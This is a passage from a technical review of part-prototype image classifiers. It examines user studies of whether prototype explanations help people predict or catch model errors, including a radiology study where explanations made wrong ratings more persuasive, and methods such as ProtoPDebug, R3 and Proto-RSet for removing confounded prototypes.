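The 96% for ProtoPNet in the third experiment seems to contradict the 54.5% in *HIVE*. The difference is probably due to the numbers on the screen. Davoodi and colleagues listed the ten matches from strongest to weakest, each with a class number and a relative confidence, which was 100% for the strongest. They told workers that the network's prediction depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If class 17 appeared six times near the top of the list, a worker could answer "17" without looking at the birds.

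This shows that people can follow the last step of the computation, but not that they understood why the network found the regions similar. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes alone led the network to the same decision as the full set. This excluded cases in which a short explanation would be incomplete, which are common for some designs. For example, ProtoPool reached the same decision on only 12% of bird images with ten prototypes, and on 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes.

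*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2023) also tested prediction. In a version of "Guess who?", 15 people saw prototypes and guessed which of ten ImageNet classes, such as toaster or snowmobile, the prototypes belonged to. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree, compared with 10% for random guessing.

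The same people unanimously judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's useful for identifying the class. These results are compatible, because one picture of a whole snowmobile is enough to identify the class even if several others show snow. The game also suits ProtoPNet better, because a ProtoTree prototype near the root has to separate large groups of classes and may reveal little about the final one. For snowmobiles, most of ProtoTree's path suggested an aeroplane. People can already recognise everyday objects such as toasters, so success with them is little evidence that prototypes help with hard identifications.

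Several recent studies also measure prediction rather than error detection. *EPIC* (2025), a method for explaining already trained networks through prototypes, showed people the explanations for a network's two highest-ranked classes. People did better than chance at identifying which class the network had chosen. In the *ProDG* study, people chose between an explanation from the network's strongest classes and one from random classes. This test is easier because a random class may look nothing like the image, while real mistakes usually involve similar classes. *DisParQ* (2026) asked 120 participants to guess which of four marked regions the model would match with a prototype, and to rate how consistently each prototype showed one part. On PartImageNet, a varied set of images, they gave similarly low ratings to all three methods compared.

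### Radiologists and persuasive mistakes

Bird experiments with lay participants may underestimate how much prototypes can help experts, who know which details matter. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested six radiologists, four of them with more than nine years of experience. The radiologists rated how likely lung nodules in CT scans were to be malignant, with help from a model called Proto-Caps. This model first scores attributes that radiologists already use, such as how sharp a nodule's margin is, and can show a prototype for each one. Its prototypes therefore correspond to named attributes, unlike those of ProtoPNet.

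Each radiologist judged 36 nodules. They saw only the model's rating for 12, the rating and attribute scores for another 12, and the rating, scores and prototypes for the other 12. The model was wrong on half of the nodules in each group. When it was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with the full explanation than with the rating alone, while adding only the scores made little difference. Their confidence in wrong ratings also tended to rise as they saw more of the explanation. A later paper on the model, *Proto-Caps*, calls the explanations "persuasive".

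This study has the control that *HIVE* lacked, so it is better evidence that prototypes can cause misplaced trust. But it is small, with only six nodules per condition on which the model was wrong. The conditions also apparently used different nodules, so one set may have been harder. The radiologists worked from a single flat image without the patient's history, which may have made them easier to sway. And the model was wrong far more often in the study than it normally is, at 93% accuracy. At that accuracy, the benefit from correct ratings could outweigh the harm from wrong ones, unless each wrong rating does much more harm than a correct one does good.

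The radiologists' opinions of the explanations did not reveal this problem. Five of the six said the attribute scores helped them determine malignancy, and three said the prototypes did. Four said the prototypes made their work easier, and one said the examples can draw attention back to details missed at first.

Other medical studies provide less evidence on whether prototypes improve decisions. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine readers of breast ultrasound images revised their ratings after seeing six prototypes and their contribution scores. For one malignant lesion, seven of the nine raised their rating or changed their answer to malignant. The contribution scores already showed the network's prediction, so the readers might have made the same changes without the prototypes. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical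 part learning*, two radiologists scored the clinical significance of ten ProtoPNet prototypes from breast scans and found the benign ones more acceptable. *Tell me why* (2025) tested only whether prototypes were consistent, and acknowledges that judging their clinical value would require a more complex study with protocols like *HIVE*.

Two studies outside medicine compared explanations with no explanation. In *CoProNN* (2024), 34 people tended to classify species more accurately with explanations than with only the model's prediction, but the paper describes this as a trend. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two groups of 25 people on a program that drives a simulated racing car. One group saw prototypical situations from the program's experience, and the other read that no explanation was available. The prototype group was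 better at anticipating failures but no more confident overall. This is the most favourable result for prototypes because it concerns errors. However, only the prototype group saw pictures of the track, and any pictures might have helped.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use one part-prototype network throughout and people who do the task as part of their work, such as bird surveyors or radiologists. They would first give their own answer, then see the network's answer and decide whether to change theirs. The researchers would assign each case at random to one of three displays:

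- the label and its probability
- the label, its probability and the network's real prototype matches, with their scores
- the label, its probability and equally attractive pictures of the predicted class that played no part in the decision

The third display matters because the heatmap studies with added photographs suggest that a photograph of the predicted species helps people whether or not the network used it. If people made better final decisions with the real matches than with either of the other displays, prototypes would help for the reason their designers give. If the real and substitute pictures helped equally, photographs from an ordinary reference book would work as well. If the real matches made people accept more labels, both correct and incorrect, the prototypes would only make the labels more persuasive.

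The researchers would have to report results separately for correct and wrong labels, and either use the network's normal error rate or recalculate the results for it. They would also need more people than most of these studies had. In one of the ProtoTree studies in *HIVE*, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15.2 points. With that much variation, two groups of 50 would have an 80% chance of revealing a difference of about 8.5 points. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, each group would need about 145 people. It would be hard to recruit that many radiologists, but a smaller number could each use all three displays, with the cases rotated so that every case appeared with every display.

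## Can people correct a model through its prototypes?

Even if prototypes do little to help people judge single decisions, they may help people repair the model. For example, ProtoPNet's automatic pruning can miss a seabird prototype that shows open water. A developer who notices it can try to remove it, and that one repair could improve many later decisions. An ordinary classifier has no prototypes to inspect and delete.

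### Why deleting a prototype is not enough

Suppose a ProtoPNet identifies a seabird species by two prototypes, open water with a weight of 2 and a wing with a weight of 1. On a typical photograph of the bird, the prototypes score 3 and 2, so the species' total is 8, and the next-highest species has 4. Deleting the water prototype reduces the total to 2, so the network chooses the other species.

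Retraining the whole network without the deleted prototype may not fix the problem, because the training photographs still show this species over water. Matching the water still lowers the loss, so the wing prototype may start matching the water instead. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) call this repair "very fragile" for that reason in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*.

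Alternatively, the developer could freeze the remaining prototypes and refit only the last layer. Raising the wing prototype's weight above 2 would restore the right answer here, but it would also add points for every other bird with a similar wing. Bontempelli and colleagues expect this repair to give poor accuracy when the confound is strong, because a network that could rely on water is unlikely to have learned a good wing prototype.

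The wing prototype may also still partly encode the water behind the bird, because a latent patch on the wing can contain information from most of the photograph. The user would see a box around a wing and have no reason to object.

### Forbidding a concept with ProtoPDebug

An earlier method, IAIA-BL, asked people to mark the irrelevant pixels in individual images and penalized prototypes that matched there. That takes a lot of work, because a mask drawn for one photograph does not fit the next. Bontempelli and colleagues designed ProtoPDebug to use judgements about prototypes instead:

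1. For each prototype, the program shows the training images that match it most strongly (five or ten in the experiments), with the matching regions highlighted.
2. The user marks regions that show a confound, and can also mark especially good ones to keep.
3. The program cuts out each marked region, passes it through the backbone and stores the resulting vector as forbidden or valid. A confound can be forbidden for one class or for all of them, since snow may be good evidence for winter but not for a wolf.
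4. The program retrains the network with two extra penalties, and the user inspects the new prototypes. The process ends when the user finds no more confounds.

The penalties use ProtoPNet's similarity score:

forget = (1/v) Σ max score(p, f), over the prototypes p and forbidden vectors f of each class

remember = −(1/v) Σ min score(p, u), over the prototypes p and valid vectors u of each class

loss = ProtoPNet's loss + λf × forget + λr × remember

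The sums run over all v classes. Suppose there are five species and only one has a forbidden vector, a patch of water. If that species' closest prototype is at a squared distance of 0.01 from the vector, the score is 4.61 (with ε at 0.0001), and the average over the five species is 0.92. Bontempelli and colleagues set λf to 100 for birds, so this adds 92 to the loss. Moving the prototype to a squared distance of 1 reduces the penalty to about 14. The penalty applies to all of that species' prototypes, so the wing prototype cannot take the water prototype's old position either.

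The remember term protects good prototypes from being lost during repeated corrections. However, it raises the lowest score between any prototype of a class and any valid vector, which pulls all the prototypes of that class towards the same examples. This could produce duplicate prototypes, which later designs tried to remove.

### Coloured squares, real backgrounds and X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues first created a confound by adding a coloured square to the training photographs of three of five bird species from CUB. Each of the three had its own colour, and the square's position was random. The test photographs had no squares. With one marked example of each colour of square, ProtoPDebug matched a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL did not, even with a mask for every training image. All the methods received feedback from the start of training, so the experiment tested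 whether feedback can prevent a model from learning a confound, not whether it can remove one already learned.

The second experiment used natural backgrounds. Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which the background misled ProtoPNet especially badly, with two prototypes per species. In each round, ten laypeople looked at the prototypes' strongest matches and decided whether each highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background. They agreed 96% of the time and took about six seconds per image. The original prototypes included branches and sky. The first correction removed most of these, but sea appeared as a new confound for another species. After the second correction, the participants accepted every prototype.

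The average F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Most of the gain came from two species, which improved by 0.26 each, while another improved by 0.01. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.72 to 0.90. The paper gives 0.68 as the starting value, but that seems to average only one prototype per species. In four of the five species, the two prototypes had identical shares afterwards, up from two before, so some may have become duplicates.

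These species were chosen because their backgrounds caused trouble, so a typical species would probably gain less. The work also grows with the number of prototypes. A person needs about five minutes per round to review ten prototypes with five images each, and would need nearly 17 hours to review 2,000.

The third experiment concerned detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where the confounds came from annotations on the images and from how they were taken. According to the first version of the paper by Bontempelli and colleagues, the training set had 7,390 negative and 250 positive images, and the test set, from other collections, had 1,147 negative and 597 positive. Over several rounds of feedback, F1 on the test set rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still a poor result. If the figure is the F1 for positive cases, labelling every X-ray positive would have scored 0.51.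 The feedback came from the research team, so the experiment does not show whether radiologists would agree on which prototypes to forbid.

### Learning from ratings

ProtoPDebug requires someone to inspect the prototypes again after each correction. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2023) instead collects ratings once and trains a separate network, called a reward model, to predict them. Online workers rated heatmaps of prototypes on bird photographs from 1 to 5, mainly by how well the highlighted region overlapped the bird. Six workers rated each heatmap, and the reward model was trained on 500 averaged ratings.

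The reward model learns from pairs of heatmaps. If it gives them rewards of rₐ and r_b, it assumes that people prefer the first with probability

exp(rₐ) / (exp(rₐ) + exp(r_b))

Pairing the ratings of 500 heatmaps produced about 49,000 comparisons. On new pairs, the reward model identified the higher-rated heatmap 90.1% of the time.

The method, called R3, then changes the prototypes in two ways. Reweighing moves a mediocre prototype towards nearby patches with high rewards by maximizing

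Σ r / (100 × d² + 1)

Here r is the prototype's reward on an image of its class, and d is its distance from the closest patch in that image. Suppose a prototype lies exactly on a patch with a reward of 0.2, and a patch with a reward of 0.9 is at a squared distance of 0.01. The sum is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. Moving the prototype onto the better patch raises the sum to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

Reweighing cannot fix a prototype surrounded by background patches, because all the nearby rewards are low. Reselection replaces such prototypes with randomly chosen patches from training images of the same class, and accepts a patch only if its average reward is high enough and no other prototype already uses it. In a VGG-19 network with 2,000 prototypes, R3 reselected 384 and reweighed 644.

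These changes leave the prototypes poorly matched to the rest of the network, so R3 finally retrains everything with ProtoPNet's original loss. The table gives accuracy on birds, with ten prototypes per species:

| Backbone | Original ProtoPNet | After changing the prototypes | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% |
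| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% |

Four of the five networks improved by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra training rather than the ratings, because the comparison didn't include a ProtoPNet that received the same extra training without any change to its prototypes.

The confounds mostly did not return after retraining, even though this final step has no penalty against background. A measure of how much of the most activated area lay on the bird rose from 73.2% to 86.1% when R3 changed the prototypes, and was 86.8% after retraining. This is better evidence than the rise in average reward from 0.47 to 0.60, because R3 had used the same reward model to choose the prototypes. But the backgrounds of most of the 200 species are probably less predictive than those of the five species chosen for ProtoPDebug.

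Too little feedback can reduce accuracy. An ensemble of the original networks reached 82.9% accuracy. R3 raised this to 84.4% with 500 ratings, made almost no difference with 300, and lowered it to 77.7% with 100. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that people may give low ratings to features, such as texture, that look confusing but help to identify the bird.

### Choosing among equally accurate last layers

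Both methods retrain the network, which is slow if a user wants to try one change after another. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this with Proto-RSet, which searches part of the Rashomon set of nearly equally good models. It keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and looks for all the last layers whose training loss is at most a chosen limit θ, usually 10% above the lowest possible loss. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately quadratic, so these last layers satisfy

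½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − lowest loss

H is a matrix that describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights change. The weights that satisfy the condition fill an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the program finds the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If there is no such part, the program displays a message that the prototype cannot be removed without exceeding the limit.

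In the seabird example, the weights are 2 for water and 1 for the wing. Suppose H has 0.04 on its diagonal and 0.03 elsewhere, the lowest loss is 0.50, and the limit is 0.55. Setting only the water's weight to zero would raise the loss by 0.08 to 0.58, which is over the limit. Also raising the wing's weight to 2.5 would reduce the increase to 0.035, so the program can offer this model. Similarly, in one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

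Storing H for every connection between 2,000 prototypes and 200 species would take 160 billion numbers, so Proto-RSet connects each prototype only to its own class, reducing this to 4 million. Across 18 combinations of dataset and backbone, computing the set took less than 20 minutes, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Accuracy held up when Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 random prototypes this way, and also when they deleted the prototypes and refitted the other weights in the ordinary way, which was much slower. These results are consistent with Bontempelli and colleagues' warning about refitting, because a random prototype is usually less important than a strong confound.

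### Laypeople removing confounded prototypes

To test Proto-RSet with users, Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares in the training photographs of 100 bird species, a different colour for each. They chose a network that had overfitted to the squares and asked online participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished, for finding almost none of the obvious cases or removing more than two prototypes from photographs without squares. The other 31 took 33.6 minutes on average and removed 81 of the 1,509 prototypes, although the researchers had counted only 27 clear cases.

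Donnelly and colleagues then applied each person's choices with four methods. The table gives averages and standard deviations, with changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalizing the weights and refitting the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

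Proto-RSet was about 45 times faster than ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. Participants used it to remove misleading prototypes from the explanation, but this did not make the network more accurate. Penalizing the weights gave nearly the same accuracy, though it does not guarantee that the weights of removed prototypes stay at zero.

Confounds remained even after good feedback. One participant found all 27 clear cases, but Proto-RSet's model still had seven prototypes mostly on squares, which the participant had missed. ProtoPDebug's model for the same participant had 21 prototypes mostly on squares.

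The two experiments with squares also don't show whether the corrected networks would ignore a square. Their test images contained no squares, so a network could still be sensitive to them and do well. Putting one species' square on photographs of another would test this directly. This test matters most for Proto-RSet, which leaves the backbone unchanged. When a user removes the water prototype, the program tends to give more weight to prototypes that match the same training photographs, and these may match partly because their vectors also encode the water.

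### A prototype that could not be removed

Donnelly and colleagues also corrected a network that sorts skin lesions into seven types. Ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers removed nine of the ten, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet reported that the tenth could not be removed, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

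This warning is useful, but it shows only that the model needs the prototype to fit the training data. Either a real sign of disease or a strong confound could trigger it. Donnelly and colleagues raised the limit on the loss from 10% to 20% in the bird study for a related reason. A low loss on photographs with planted squares is a poor guide to how well a model works on photographs without them.

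They got around the warning by adding 25 randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes, nine of which were mostly background. After they removed those nine and all ten original targets, 27 prototypes remained and accuracy was the same as at the start. The user got an acceptable set of pictures, but the model was larger than before, and nobody tested whether the new prototypes encoded the same background in a less visible way.

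### When feedback has a clear meaning

Elhadri and colleagues point out that ProtoPDebug and R3 both need each prototype to stand for one concept, because people cannot easily judge a mixture. If a prototype matches a beak in some photographs and a branch in others, deleting it with Proto-RSet removes both. ProtoPDebug handles this better in principle, since users can forbid the branch and keep the beak. But if the network gives the beak and the branch nearly the same vector, pushing prototypes away from one also pushes them away from the other, unless retraining separates the two vectors. R3's ratings cover one image at a time, so they can miss a prototype that matches different body parts in different images, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

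Feedback also depends on the heatmap. If its boxes are misplaced, like those Xu-Darme and colleagues found, users could delete good prototypes, and with ProtoPDebug they would also put the wrong regions on the forbidden list.

The 96% agreement among laypeople was on an easy question, whether a patch showed a bird or its surroundings. Deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray is a symptom or an artefact takes expertise. Some confounds, such as the JPEG compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, are hardly visible in a prototype, and a user might mark the affected prototypes as worth keeping.
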